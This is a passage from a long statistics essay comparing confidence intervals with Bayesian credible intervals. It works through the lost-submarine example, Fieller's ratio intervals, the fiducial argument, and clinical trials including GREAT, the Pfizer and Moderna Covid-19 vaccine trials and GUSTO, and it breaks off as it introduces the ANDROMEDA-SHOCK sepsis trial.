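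The psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich objected that some of the statements are correct under other common meanings of "probability". The survey did presuppose one view, since Hoekstra and colleagues rejected the first four statements because frequentist statistics assigns no probabilities to unknown constants. A Bayesian with a flat prior would accept all four. The professor's interval implies an estimate of 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.077, so this Bayesian's posterior probability that the mean is above 0 would be over 99.9%.

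This objection is weaker because the professor's instructions mention no prior, and without one the four statements do not follow from the result on a Bayesian view either. The "95% confident" statement is more debatable, since some textbooks use those words as shorthand for coverage.

Some of the answers are also inconsistent on any view of probability. If the mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, it must have at least a 95% probability of being above 0. But 59% of the researchers accepted the first statement and only 38% accepted the second, so at least 21% accepted only the first. The researchers can't all have been applying a coherent Bayesian reading.

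García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, criticised the survey's format because respondents had to answer every question and every "true" counted as a misreading, so a firm misconception could not be distinguished from a guess. They repeated the survey with two extra statements that they considered correct. First-year students accepted both kinds of statement equally often, while master's students favoured the supposedly correct ones, especially when the analysis excluded answers they would rather have left blank.

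However, one of the "correct" additions gave the professor's computed range a 0.95 probability of containing the true mean. Lytsy and colleagues dispute this, so we cannot use the replication to determine how many people misread intervals until we decide who is right. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana defend their reading by comparing the interval to a scratch card from a stack in which 95% are winners. Nobody can ever scratch the card, and its owner never learns anything else about it. The submarine example corresponds to a stack in which some of the winning cards look different from the losing ones.

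### Two bubbles and a hatch

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) adapts the example from older statistical papers, including one by B. L. Welch (1939). A submarine 10 metres long lies on the seabed, with a rescue hatch at its midpoint. Two bubbles rise from it independently, each equally likely to come from any point along the hull. Rescuers see where the bubbles surface and have one chance to drop a line to the hatch.

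One possible confidence interval is the stretch between the two bubbles. It contains the hatch exactly when the bubbles come from opposite sides of the hatch. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side, so this happens half the time, and the stretch is a valid 50% confidence interval wherever the submarine is. Using 50% instead of 95% keeps the arithmetic simple.

The rescuers can also see how far apart the bubbles are. Call this distance *d*, in metres, and let *m* be the midpoint between the bubbles. Both bubbles must come from the hull, so *m* can be at most 5 − *d*/2 from the hatch in either direction. Among all pairs of bubbles that are *d* apart, *m* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that stretch, whose length is 10 − *d*. The interval contains the hatch when *m* is within *d*/2 of it, which is a stretch of length *d*. So:

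coverage at distance *d* = *d* / (10 − *d*), for *d* up to 5

coverage at distance *d* = 1, for *d* above 5

If the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart, the interval is certain to contain the true value, because each half of the submarine is only 5 metres long and the bubbles must have come from different halves.

The average over all distances should still be 50%. Short distances are more common than long ones, and the probability density of *d* is (10 − *d*)/50. Weighting the coverage by this density gives:

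for *d* from 0 to 5: ∫ *d*/(10 − *d*) × (10 − *d*)/50 d*d* = ∫ *d*/50 d*d* = 0.25

for *d* from 5 to 10: ∫ 1 × (10 − *d*)/50 d*d* = 0.25

The bubbles are more than 5 metres apart a quarter of the time, and the interval is then always right. The other three quarters of the time, it is right in one case out of three. Overall, the interval is right with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.50.

When the bubbles are 1 metre apart, coverage is 1/9, or 11%. A rescuer who then gave the interval a 50% probability of containing the hatch would be badly wrong over a long run of such sightings. This criticism uses only long-run frequencies, which are what frequentists mean by probability, and needs no prior.

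Coverage is an average over data sets, and intervals can contain the true value much more often for some kinds of data set than for others. This does no harm if nobody can tell which kind they have, but here anyone can tell from the distance between the bubbles. Statisticians use the term "recognisable subset" or "relevant subset" for a group of data sets that can be identified in this way and in which coverage differs from the stated figure.

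### Several intervals with the same 50%

The stretch between the bubbles is only one of many valid 50% intervals for the hatch. Another extends 1.46 metres either side of the midpoint, whatever the distance between the bubbles. A third covers the middle half of all the positions the hatch could possibly occupy. Their coverage depends on the distance in different ways:

| Distance between bubbles | Stretch between the bubbles | Midpoint ± 1.46 m | Middle half of possible positions |
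|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 5% | 31% | 50% |
| 1 m | 11% | 33% | 50% |
| 2.5 m | 33% | 39% | 50% |
| 5 m | 100% | 59% | 50% |
| 8 m | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Average over all distances | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the bubbles surface at 1 and 1.5 metres along some line. The three intervals are then 0.5, 2.9 and 4.75 metres long, each inside the next. If each had a 50% probability of containing the hatch, there would be zero probability that the hatch was in the 4.25 metres of seabed inside the longest interval but outside the shortest. But the hatch could easily be there. Ronald Fisher warned of contradictions of this kind when Neyman first presented confidence intervals in 1934.

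The middle-half interval is also the Bayesian credible interval under a flat prior for the hatch's position. Its 50% holds at every distance between the bubbles, so learning the distance gives no reason to revise it. But frequentists usually compare intervals with equal coverage by how often they exclude wrong values, and the middle-half interval does poorly by that standard. The best interval by that standard in Morey and colleagues' comparison is the stretch between the bubbles, with any impossible positions removed. It averages 2.5 metres, against 3.3 for the middle half.

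The trimmed interval can be misleading once the data are known. Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres produce an interval from 1 to 1.5. Bubbles at −3.5 and 6 metres produce the same interval, because a hatch within 5 metres of both must lie between 1 and 1.5. The interval contains the hatch 5% of the time with the close bubbles and always with the distant ones. Someone given only the two limits could not tell which pair of bubbles produced them.

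### The same problem in an ordinary interval

Miller and Ulrich dismissed the submarine as artificial. In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied with the example of the *t* interval, the standard confidence interval for a mean when the spread of the data is unknown. Its width depends on the sample's standard deviation, which may be higher or lower than the true one. Samples that overestimate the spread produce wide intervals, which contain the true mean more often.

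In their example, ten observations have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.21, so the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4. If the true standard deviation were 0.15, the sample would have overestimated it by a factor of 1.4. When samples overestimate it by that much, 99.8% of their intervals contain the true mean. When the sample standard deviation is 0.7 times the true one, only 89% do.

Researchers can pick any width in advance and call the intervals above it "wide", even if they don't know the true standard deviation. Whatever width they pick, wide intervals have more than 95% coverage and narrow ones have less. Morey and colleagues replaced "probability" with the nonsense word "bunky" to show that the problem does not come from the word itself. If a wide interval is 95% bunky because 95% of all *t* intervals contain the true value, it is also more than 95% bunky because more than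 95% of wide intervals do.

The weak point in this argument is that the excess over 95% depends on the unknown spread and could be negligible. Robert Buehler set out formal criteria for recognisable subsets in 1959, and in 1963 he and Alan Feddersen gave a stronger example using only two observations. The 50% *t* interval then runs from one observation to the other, as with the bubbles. They showed that when the average of the two values is close to zero relative to the gap between them, which can be checked from the data alone, coverage exceeds 50% by at least a fixed margin, whatever the true mean and spread are.

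This problem is minor for most trials. In a trial with hundreds of patients, the sample's spread is close to the true spread, so the interval's width is almost no guide to whether it contains the true value. Ratios can cause much larger problems.

### A 95% interval that contains every number

Health economists often want to know how much a treatment costs per unit of benefit. Suppose that in a trial a new drug costs an estimated £1,000 more per patient than the old one (standard error £1,000) and adds an estimated 0.05 years of healthy life (standard error 0.05), and that the errors in the two estimates are independent. The estimated ratio is £20,000 per healthy year gained.

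The statistician Edgar Fieller devised the standard exact method for finding a confidence interval for such a ratio. If the true ratio is *R*, then the extra cost minus *R* times the extra benefit should be zero apart from random error. One divides this difference by its standard error and keeps every *R* for which the result is between −1.96 and 1.96. For this trial:

*R* = £20,000: (1,000 − 1,000) / 1,414 = 0

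*R* = £0: 1,000 / 1,000 = 1.00

*R* = £100,000: (1,000 − 5,000) / 5,099 = −0.78

*R* = −£20,000: (1,000 + 1,000) / 1,414 = 1.41

The last figure is the largest that any ratio produces, and it is well below 1.96. The test therefore rejects no ratio, and the 95% confidence interval is the whole number line. This happens because the benefit could be zero, and dividing by a number near zero can give almost any answer. A negative ratio means either that the drug costs more and does harm or that it saves money and helps.

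If the standard error of the cost were £250 instead, Fieller's method would rule out only the ratios between about −£19,500 and £5,500. The "interval" would be two separate pieces, each extending to infinity. When the benefit is clearly established, the method gives a range with two finite ends.

The first result is the whole number line, which is certain to contain the true ratio, so giving it a 95% probability would be wrong. Fieller's method still has 95% coverage overall. Because its whole-line intervals always contain the true ratio, its other intervals must contain it less than 95% of the time.

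Some confidence intervals can also be empty. Morey and colleagues discuss one for the share of the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between groups. With three groups of ten people, a small change in the data turns a 68% interval of 0 to 0.01, which looks extremely precise, into an empty one. The data provide about as little information about the true share in both cases.

Gelman (2014), in *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals*, uses such cases to criticize the phrase "we can be 95% confident". He thinks the phrase is fine in many simple problems, but that it makes no sense to be 95% confident of something one knows to be false, or of something one knows to be true, such as that a number lies somewhere on the number line.

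### Neyman's refusal and the choice of a purpose

None of these examples contradicts Neyman's theory, because he refused to attach the 95% to a computed interval. In 1941 he went further and denied that the interval supports even a belief about the true value. In his view, we merely "decide to behave as if we actually knew" that the true value lies between the limits. Egon Pearson, who worked with Neyman on the theory of tests, saw no inconsistency in giving the same interval two different probabilities if each belongs to a different rule for computing intervals.

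Refusing to give a single computed interval a 95% probability is consistent, but it leaves the reader of a single trial with very little. Arthur Bowley made this complaint when Neyman presented the theory in 1934, and wondered whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick". He wanted to know the probability that the true value lay within the limits, and thought that finding it required a judgement about which values were likely beforehand.

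In *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem*, Almudevar (2026) thinks the trouble comes from asking for an interval without saying what it is for. A crew with one attempt should drop the line at the midpoint between the bubbles, and no interval would change that decision. If the crew plans to search a whole stretch of seabed, its length matters, and the crew can look for the interval that gives a 50% chance of success with the least searching on average.

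The solution has the crew search every possible position when the bubbles are at least 2.93 metres apart, which always finds the hatch. When the bubbles are closer together, the interval shrinks to a single point and the crew has practically no chance. Each case occurs half the time, so coverage is 50%. The average length is 2.36 metres, even shorter than that of the trimmed interval. If the length of the search matters only when the search succeeds, the best choice is instead the fixed interval of 1.46 metres either side of the midpoint, with the impossible positions removed.

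Almudevar concludes that having many valid intervals is an advantage, since different purposes call for different ones. This is a good answer to the complaint that confidence intervals are not unique, but it doesn't help with the probability that a single computed interval contains the hatch. The interval that minimises searching has 50% coverage, but once the crew has seen the bubbles, it is either certain to contain the hatch or almost certain to miss it. Trial reports also have many readers, who rarely share a single purpose for which to choose an interval.

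### Ninety-five per cent as a forecast

Scott Lee of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention argues in two 2026 papers that frequentists can say more about a computed interval than Neyman allowed. *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* gives the example of a patient who tests positive for flu. Her probability of having it, calculated as for the home HIV test, is 81%. She either has flu or does not, but no doctor would refuse to use the 81% for that reason. Lee thinks frequentists should likewise be free to give a probability that a computed interval contains the true value, even though it either does or does not.

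Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, treats the 95% as a forecast and scores it. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who follows Neyman and always states that the interval contains the true value is in effect forecasting 100%, which scores 0.05 on average for 95% intervals. Always forecasting 95% scores 0.0475 on average, which is only slightly better but is the best score any constant forecast can achieve.

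For the submarine, always forecasting 100% scores 0.50 and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Lee then lets the forecaster use the distance between the bubbles, which reduces the score to about 0.12 in simulations. An interval 2.5 metres long gets a forecast of 33%, which matches *d*/(10 − *d*). These forecasts also remove the contradiction between the nested intervals. With bubbles half a metre apart, the three intervals get forecasts of 5%, 31% and 50%, which leaves plenty of probability for the seabed between them.

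So Lee accepts that the advertised coverage can be wrong for a particular interval, and recommends revising it when the interval has a feature that bears on whether it contains the true value. The revision needs no prior if the feature changes coverage in the same way whatever the true value is. If the change depends on the true value, Lee returns to the advertised 95%, arguing that any other forecast would do better for some true values and worse for others.

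In Buehler and Feddersen's group of samples, coverage exceeds 50% by at least a fixed margin for every true mean and spread. A forecast slightly above 50% would therefore always score better there than a forecast of 50%, even though the exact coverage depends on the unknown mean and spread.

For readers of trials, statistical significance is a more important clue to whether an interval contains the true value. Every significant 95% interval excludes the true value if the treatment has no effect, but most contain it if the effect is large. The right revision to the 95% forecast therefore depends on the effect the trial set out to measure, so Lee's method would leave the forecast unchanged. GREAT's result was significant, and a reader with some idea of how often such treatments work would have reason to choose a different figure.

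### From covering to halving

Even if we accept a 95% forecast for GREAT's interval, it gives no probability that home treatment at least halved the odds of death. The interval runs from 0.24 to 0.97, and the 95% could be divided in any way between odds ratios below 0.5 and those above it, including all on one side.

The four priors from the GREAT analysis show how little the two questions have to do with each other. Each posterior distribution gives a probability that the true odds ratio lies between 0.24 and 0.97, and another that it is 0.5 or less:

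| Prior | Probability that GREAT's interval contains the true odds ratio | Probability of halving |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 95% | 55% |
| Cardiologist | 99% | 0.1% |
| Sceptical | 91% | 9% |
| Optimistic | 99% | 54% |

The cardiologist and the optimist would make the same forecast about whether the interval covers the true value, yet one considers halving about 500 times as probable as the other does. Even an undisputed forecast about coverage would therefore not settle how probable halving is.

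Using intervals of many different levels does not get round this. A one-sided 55% confidence interval for GREAT contains all odds ratios below about 0.5, so a 55% forecast for that interval may seem to give a 55% probability that the treatment at least halves the odds. But the forecast applies to a rule whose limit varies from trial to trial, and we chose the 55% level after seeing the data, to put the limit at 0.5. The range "0.5 or less" is fixed, so the true odds ratio is inside it in every repetition of the trial or in none.

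Morey and colleagues make the same point about the death penalty in Florida, where the law barred the execution of people with a true IQ below 70. A court would want the probability that a particular defendant's true IQ is below 70. The law, not the data, sets this limit, so no confidence interval method can supply that probability.

Fisher thought he could get such probabilities without a prior, using a method he introduced in 1930 and called the fiducial argument. In GREAT, the estimate on the log scale equals the true effect plus a random error, and the error has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.362 whatever the true effect is. After seeing the estimate of −0.736, Fisher would keep the same distribution for the error and subtract the error from the estimate. The true effect then has a normal distribution centred on −0.736 with the same standard deviation, and the probability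 of halving is 0.55.

Unlike Lee's forecast, Fisher's fiducial argument gives a full distribution over effect sizes. For the submarine, it gives the middle half of the possible positions, the interval whose 50% still holds once the bubbles have been seen. Fisher understood that a probability must take account of any recognisable subset, but he believed that the *t* interval had none. Buehler and Feddersen's example showed that it has one. When several quantities are unknown, different versions of the argument can also lead to different distributions, and most statisticians gave it up.

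For a trial, the questionable step is assuming that the error's distribution stays the same once the estimate is known. Someone who thinks large effects are rare will suspect that an estimate as large as GREAT's is partly due to chance. The cardiologist's posterior mean was −0.310, so by the cardiologist's reckoning the most likely error was −0.426, well away from zero. The distribution stays the same only under a flat prior, which treats all true effects as equally plausible beforehand. Fisher reserved the fiducial argument for cases with no prior knowledge, but the doctors in Grampian already knew that thrombolytic drugs save lives and were asking how much difference a couple of hours would make.

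## Two Covid-19 vaccine trials: when both kinds of interval give the same numbers

The probability that GREAT's treatment halved the odds of death was 0.001 under one prior and 0.55 under another. The choice of prior hardly mattered in the two large Covid-19 vaccine trials of 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech analysed their trial with a Bayesian method and Moderna used a frequentist one, but the results look almost the same.

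Both trials compared a vaccine with a placebo and estimated vaccine efficacy, the percentage by which the vaccine lowers the rate of disease. An efficacy of 0% means no effect and 50% means half as many cases, so "halving" here means an efficacy of 50% or more. Pfizer's trial had 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, according to the FDA's (2020) briefing document for its advisers. Moderna's had 11 and 185, according to the European Academy of Neurology's summary, *Efficacy and safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 vaccine*. The rules for success come from an online comparison of the trials, *Vaccine efficacies (with COVID-19 examples)*.

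| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, vaccine against placebo | 8 against 162 | 11 against 185 |
| Estimated efficacy | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| 95% interval | 90.3% to 97.6% | 89.3% to 96.8% |
| Kind of interval | Credible | Confidence |
| Rule for success | Over 98.6% probability that efficacy exceeds 30% | One-sided p below 0.0227 for an efficacy of 30% or less |

The success rules are also similar. Pfizer's statisticians set the threshold at 98.6% to keep the type I error rate at 2.5%, so their Bayesian trial also had a frequentist guarantee. The threshold was not very high, since the trial would have met it even with 55 of the 170 cases in the vaccine group, an estimated efficacy of 52%.

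### From efficacy to a share of the cases

Pfizer's calculation does not work on efficacy directly. It works on the share of all cases that occur in the vaccine group. Suppose both groups have the same amount of follow-up and the placebo group has 100 cases. With efficacy *E*, written as a fraction, the vaccine group has 100 × (1 − *E*) cases. Its share *s* of the total is therefore

*s* = (1 − *E*) / (2 − *E*)

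and the way back is

*E* = 1 − *s* / (1 − *s*)

An efficacy of 0% corresponds to a share of one half, 30% to 0.412, 50% to one third and 95% to 0.048.

Each case then resembles the toss of a biased coin that lands in the vaccine group with probability *s*. The likelihood of 8 cases there and 162 elsewhere is proportional to *s*⁸(1 − *s*)¹⁶². The prior comes from the beta family of distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1. The height of Beta(*a*, *b*) at *s* is proportional to *s*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *s*)ᵇ⁻¹, the same form as the likelihood, so multiplying the two just adds the exponents:

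prior: Beta(0.700102, 1)

data: 8 cases in the vaccine group, 162 in the placebo group

posterior: Beta(0.700102 + 8, 1 + 162) = Beta(8.7, 163)

The prior therefore has about as much weight as 1.7 extra cases, compared with 170 real ones. Its unusual first parameter sets the average share at 0.412, which corresponds to 30% efficacy.

The middle 95% of Beta(8.7, 163) runs from a share of about 0.023 to about 0.088. Adjusted for the vaccine group's slightly shorter follow-up, these shares convert back to efficacies of 97.6% and 90.3%. Ji and Yuan (2026) reproduced the published interval this way in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis* and found a posterior mean efficacy of 94.6%. The better-known 95.0% is the plain estimate, which uses no prior.

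### The exact interval for the same counts

A frequentist can use the same coin to calculate, for every possible share, how often 170 cases would include 8 or fewer in the vaccine group, and how often they would include 8 or more. The exact 95% confidence interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains the shares for which both probabilities are at least 2.5%. It runs from about 0.021 to 0.091, which corresponds to an efficacy between 90.0% and 97.9%.

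The confidence limits are close to 90.3% and 97.6% because the two methods use nearly the same beta distributions. The lower confidence limit for the share cuts off the bottom 2.5% of Beta(8, 163), and the upper limit cuts off the top 2.5% of Beta(9, 162). Pfizer's posterior was Beta(8.7, 163), which differs from these by at most one case in each group.

*Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* (Wei, Wang and Yin, 2022) compares two Bayesian and three frequentist intervals for these counts. The lower limits range from 89.9% to 90.5% and the upper limits from 97.6% to 97.9%. The two kinds of interval also nearly match for Moderna's trial. Pfizer's prior with Moderna's counts gives a Beta(11.7, 186) posterior and, if follow-up was equal, a credible interval of 89.4% to 96.8%. Moderna's confidence interval was 89.3% to 96.8%.

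The two intervals are so close that their labels are easy to confuse. Ji and Yuan point out that the published report of Pfizer's trial called its credible interval a confidence interval in the text. This error did not affect the numbers, but the two kinds of interval support different probability statements. Ji and Yuan calculate a 98% probability that the efficacy exceeds 90%. The frequentist counterpart is that if the efficacy were exactly 90%, only about 2.4% of such trials would have 8 or fewer of the 170 cases in the vaccine group. Only the first statement gives a probability that the vaccine is more than 90% effective, and it requires a prior.

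### Did the vaccine at least halve the cases?

If the vaccine had exactly halved the cases, we would expect about 57 of the 170, or one third, to be in the vaccine group. Under that assumption, the probability of 8 or fewer is below 10⁻¹⁹. The posterior probability that the vaccine group's true share of cases is one third or more, meaning the vaccine cut cases by half or less, is also below 10⁻¹⁹.

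Even a much more sceptical prior would leave almost no doubt that the vaccine at least halves cases. The sceptical prior from the GREAT analysis, centred on no effect with 95% of its probability on ratios between 0.5 and 2, is strong for these data. It would lower the estimated efficacy to about 84%, below the whole of Pfizer's credible interval, but the probability of failing to halve the cases would still be less than one in a billion. For that probability to reach 5%, a reader would need a prior centred on 30% efficacy and carrying as much weight as about 390 cases, more than twice as many as the trial observed. No earlier trial of the vaccine could have justified such a prior.

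Probabilities like 10⁻¹⁹ should not be taken literally, because they assume a flawless trial. Wei and colleagues consider one possible flaw, a diagnostic test that detects fewer cases among the vaccinated. If the test caught 90% of cases in the vaccine group and all of those in the placebo group, the true efficacy would be 94.5% instead of 95.0%. For this flaw to hide a failure to halve the cases, the test would have had to miss about nine in ten cases in the vaccine group (73 of 81) and none in the placebo group, which is a better reason for confidence than the tiny probability.

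### Why the numbers converge

As cases accumulate, the likelihood concentrates on a narrower range of effects, while the prior stays the same. A smooth prior is nearly flat over a narrow range, so multiplying the likelihood by it changes little. The height of the prior varies by a factor of about 1.5 across Pfizer's credible interval. By March 2021 the trial had 927 cases, and the prior varied by a factor of only 1.14 across the narrower interval from that analysis.

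Gasparini, Di Trani and Ratta (2026), in *New, Shorter Small-Sample Intervals for Vaccine Efficacy*, calculated both kinds of interval for the whole trial and for several subgroups, using Pfizer's prior:

| Group | Cases, vaccine against placebo | Credible interval | Exact confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, March 2021 | 77 against 850 | 89.0% to 93.1% | 89.0% to 93.2% |
| All, November 2020 | 8 against 162 | 90.3% to 97.6% | 90.0% to 97.9% |
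| Aged 65 and over, November 2020 | 1 against 19 | 71.7% to 99.2% | 66.7% to 99.9% |
| Brazil, November 2020 | 1 against 8 | 29.6% to 98.4% | 8.3% to 99.7% |

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains this pattern in general. With enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the usual frequentist estimate, with the usual standard error as its standard deviation. The 95% credible interval and the 95% confidence interval then nearly coincide, whatever the prior.

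The theorem requires a prior that is smooth near the true value and gives that region some probability. A reader who rules out any efficacy above 80% in advance will never arrive at 95%. The number of unknown quantities must also stay fixed as the data grow. The true value can't lie at the edge of the possible range, as it would for a perfect vaccine, which would have no cases in the vaccine group however long the trial ran. Finally, the information must grow, which in a vaccine trial means more cases, not just more participants.

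Both intervals also depend on the model being right. If the diagnostic test misses cases among vaccinated people, more data will bring the two intervals together around the same wrong efficacy. Agreement between a Bayesian and a frequentist analysis therefore does not show that a trial was sound.

Where the conditions hold, the credible interval also has nearly the coverage that a confidence interval guarantees. Wei and colleagues calculated the coverage of credible intervals based on Pfizer's prior, at true efficacies from 50% to 100%. With 10 cases, coverage averaged 96.0% but fell to 86.2% at the worst efficacy. With 500 cases, it averaged 95.0% and fell no lower than 93.2%. The exact confidence interval's coverage never fell below 95%, but it averaged 98.6% with 10 cases, so the interval is wider than necessary. Because cases come in whole numbers, no interval of either kind can have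 exactly 95% coverage at every efficacy.

Wei and colleagues favour the exact interval once a trial has 60 cases, because by then its coverage guarantee makes it hardly any wider than the others. A regulator has good reason to agree, because the lower limit decides whether a vaccine meets the standard, and with Pfizer's prior and 60 cases that limit could exceed the true efficacy up to 5.1% of the time, about twice the intended 2.5%. A Bayesian would answer that 5.1% is the worst case over a range of efficacies, and that the interval should be judged by its performance over the plausible ones.

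### Flat on which scale?

A prior can be flat on only one scale at a time, so two flat priors can differ even though both are meant to express no opinion. A prior that is flat on efficacy from 0% to 100% gives a 50% probability to rate ratios between 1 and 0.5, 25% to ratios between 0.5 and 0.25, 12.5% to the next halving, and so on. A prior that is flat on the log of the rate ratio gives each of these steps the same probability, so it puts far more weight on a vaccine that cuts cases by 95%.

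Pfizer's prior has the same ambiguity. Ji and Yuan call it conservative because its average share of cases corresponds to an efficacy of 30%. But its median efficacy is 41%, and it gives a 46% probability that the vaccine at least halves cases and a 19% probability that efficacy is above 90%. Its average efficacy is minus infinity, because it allows for a harmful vaccine that multiplies cases without limit. Of the scales in common use, the prior is centred on 30% only on the scale of shares.

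A flat prior on the vaccine group's share of cases gives a 33% probability that the vaccine at least halves the risk of Covid-19, less than Pfizer's prior does. *A look at Biontech/Pfizer's Bayesian analysis of their Covid-19 vaccine trial* (2020), a blog post written when the trial had 94 cases, applied the flat prior to a split of 8 cases in the vaccine group and 86 in the placebo group. The credible interval for efficacy was 81.1% to 95.4%. Pfizer's own prior gives about 81.6% to 95.6%.

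The final counts of 8 and 162 leave even less room for the choice of scale:

| Prior | Posterior for the share | 95% credible interval for efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on the log rate ratio | Beta(8, 162) | 90.9% to 97.9% |
| Pfizer's | Beta(8.7, 163) | 90.3% to 97.6% |
| Flat on the share of cases | Beta(9, 163) | 90.1% to 97.5% |
| Flat on efficacy, 0% to 100% | Beta(9, 161) | 90.0% to 97.5% |

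Changing the scale amounts to adding or removing a case or two. This makes little difference with 170 cases, but with the nine from Brazil, the probability of halving ranges from 0.83 to 0.96 across the same four priors.

Harold Jeffreys's rule for constructing priors leads to the same posterior whichever scale one starts from. Here it gives Beta(0.5, 0.5), and with this prior Wei and colleagues' interval is 90.5% to 97.7%. The rule removes the arbitrary choice of scale, but nobody believes the resulting prior, which gives a 39% probability that the vaccine at least halves the cases and the same probability that it at least doubles them.

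### GUSTO: 30,000 patients and an even chance

With enough data the two kinds of interval agree, but the answer they agree on can still be inconclusive. The GUSTO trial, published in 1993, compared clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack. The newer drug, tissue plasminogen activator (t-PA), cost about ten times as much as the older streptokinase. The investigators considered it clinically important to reduce mortality by one percentage point, or one life saved per 100 patients.

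Of 10,343 patients on t-PA, 652 died (6.3%), against 1,473 of 20,173 on streptokinase (7.3%). For the difference in risk:

estimate = 7.30 − 6.30 = 1.00 percentage point

standard error = √(0.063 × 0.937/10,343 + 0.073 × 0.927/20,173) = 0.0030, or 0.30 points

95% confidence interval = 1.00 ± 1.96 × 0.30 = 0.41 to 1.59 points

The interval excludes zero (p = 0.001). With a flat prior, the probability that t-PA saves more lives than streptokinase is over 0.999. The probability that it saves at least one more life per 100 patients is 0.50, because the estimate falls almost exactly on that threshold. Brophy and Joseph (1995) reported 0.48 for this second probability in *Placing Trials in Context Using Bayesian Analysis*.

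### Earlier trials as the prior

Brophy and Joseph built priors from two earlier comparisons of the drugs, GISSI-2 and ISIS-3, which together had 48,000 patients. When they gave each earlier patient the same weight as a GUSTO patient, the probability that t-PA was better at preventing death fell to 17%. With half weight, it was 44%. The chance of a gain of at least one percentage point was negligible in both analyses, and they advised restraint in adopting t-PA.

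Adding up the deaths and patients on each drug across the three trials reproduces the 17%. The totals are 3,063 deaths among 34,461 patients on t-PA (8.9%) and 3,857 among 44,349 on streptokinase (8.7%). But GUSTO's patients had a lower risk of death on either drug, about 7% compared with 9% to 11% in the earlier trials, and GUSTO gave streptokinase to almost twice as many patients as t-PA. Its low-risk patients therefore make up 45% of the streptokinase total and only 30% of the t-PA total. Pooling the patients this way makes streptokinase look better than it would in any fair comparison.

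Comparing the drugs within each trial before combining the differences avoids the problem. The death rate with t-PA was 0.64 percentage points higher than with streptokinase in GISSI-2 (standard error 0.40) and 0.24 points lower in ISIS-3 (standard error 0.37). Together these differences give a prior centred on a death rate 0.16 points higher with t-PA, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The weighted average of this prior and the GUSTO result is a death rate 0.36 points lower with t-PA, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

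| Weight on earlier trials | t-PA better: Brophy and Joseph | t-PA better: within trials | Gain of 1 point or more: Brophy and Joseph | Gain of 1 point or more: within trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.17 | 0.96 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Half | 0.44 | 0.99 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |
| None | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

So the earlier trials give little reason to doubt that t-PA was better but, if they are relevant to GUSTO, strong reason to doubt a gain of a full point.

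The main objection is that the earlier trials tested a different treatment. GUSTO gave t-PA on an accelerated schedule, with more aggressive use of intravenous heparin, a drug that prevents new clots. The earlier trials gave heparin under the skin or not at all, starting 12 hours after treatment in GISSI-2 and 4 hours after in ISIS-3. ISIS-3 also used a slightly different form of t-PA. Brophy and Joseph list these differences themselves, and offer the range of weights so that readers can decide how much the differences matter.

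The data give the objection some support. GUSTO's result differs from the combined earlier result by 1.16 points, or 2.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 230 times. If the new schedule explains the gap, giving the earlier result full weight is wrong. But GUSTO was also unblinded, and 9.5% of its t-PA patients had bypass surgery, compared with 8.5% of its streptokinase patients, so the schedule is not the only possible explanation.

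A similar dispute followed when Brophy and Joseph (1997), in *Bayesian interim statistical analysis of randomised trials*, argued that TRACE, a trial of another heart drug, could have stopped sooner if its data had been pooled with those of two earlier trials. Køber and colleagues, who had taken part in TRACE, replied that one-year mortality had ranged from 10% to 23% across the three trials. Earlier trials can still serve as a prior despite such differences, but however many patients they included, someone has to judge how far their results apply to the new trial.

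### Size and distance

Pfizer's efficacy analysis had 36,523 participants and GREAT had 311, yet near its estimate the vaccine trial measured a relative effect no more precisely than GREAT did. The standard error of Pfizer's log rate ratio is √(1/8 + 1/162) = 0.362, and the standard error of GREAT's log odds ratio was also 0.362. An effective vaccine leaves few cases in the vaccinated group, and that smaller count contributes most of the standard error.

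What separates the two trials is how far the estimate lies from the threshold:

| Trial and claim | Distance from estimate to threshold, in standard errors | Flat-prior probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GREAT: odds of death halved | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Pfizer: cases halved | 6.4 | over 0.9999 |
| GUSTO: any reduction in deaths | 3.3 | over 0.999 |
| GUSTO: reduction of 1 point or more | 0.01 | 0.50 |
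| GUSTO: risk of death halved | 12 | below 0.0001 |

More patients would do little to settle whether there is a one-point gain, because that threshold is so close to the estimate. The same is true of the claim of halving in GREAT. A trial a hundred times as large as GUSTO with the same death rates would still give a probability of 0.47 for a one-point gain.

GUSTO's investigators had planned for at least an 80% chance of detecting a one-point reduction, where "detecting" meant obtaining an interval that excludes zero. They obtained such an interval. Again with a flat prior, they would have needed an estimate of about 1.6 points for a 97.5% probability that the reduction was at least one point.

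## ANDROMEDA-SHOCK: a result short of significance, and the larger trial that followed

GUSTO's interval excluded zero, and the dispute was about whether the benefit was big enough to matter. An interval that just includes "no effect" doesn't rule out a benefit, though many readers conclude that it does. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial in septic shock, shows why that conclusion is a mistake and how easily readers can overcorrect for it.

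In septic shock, an infection disrupts the circulation so badly that organs receive too little blood. Doctors give fluids and drugs to restore the flow, and they need a sign of when to stop. Many rely on the lactate level in the blood. A cheaper sign is capillary refill time, which a doctor measures by pressing a fingertip until it turns pale and timing how long the colour takes to return.

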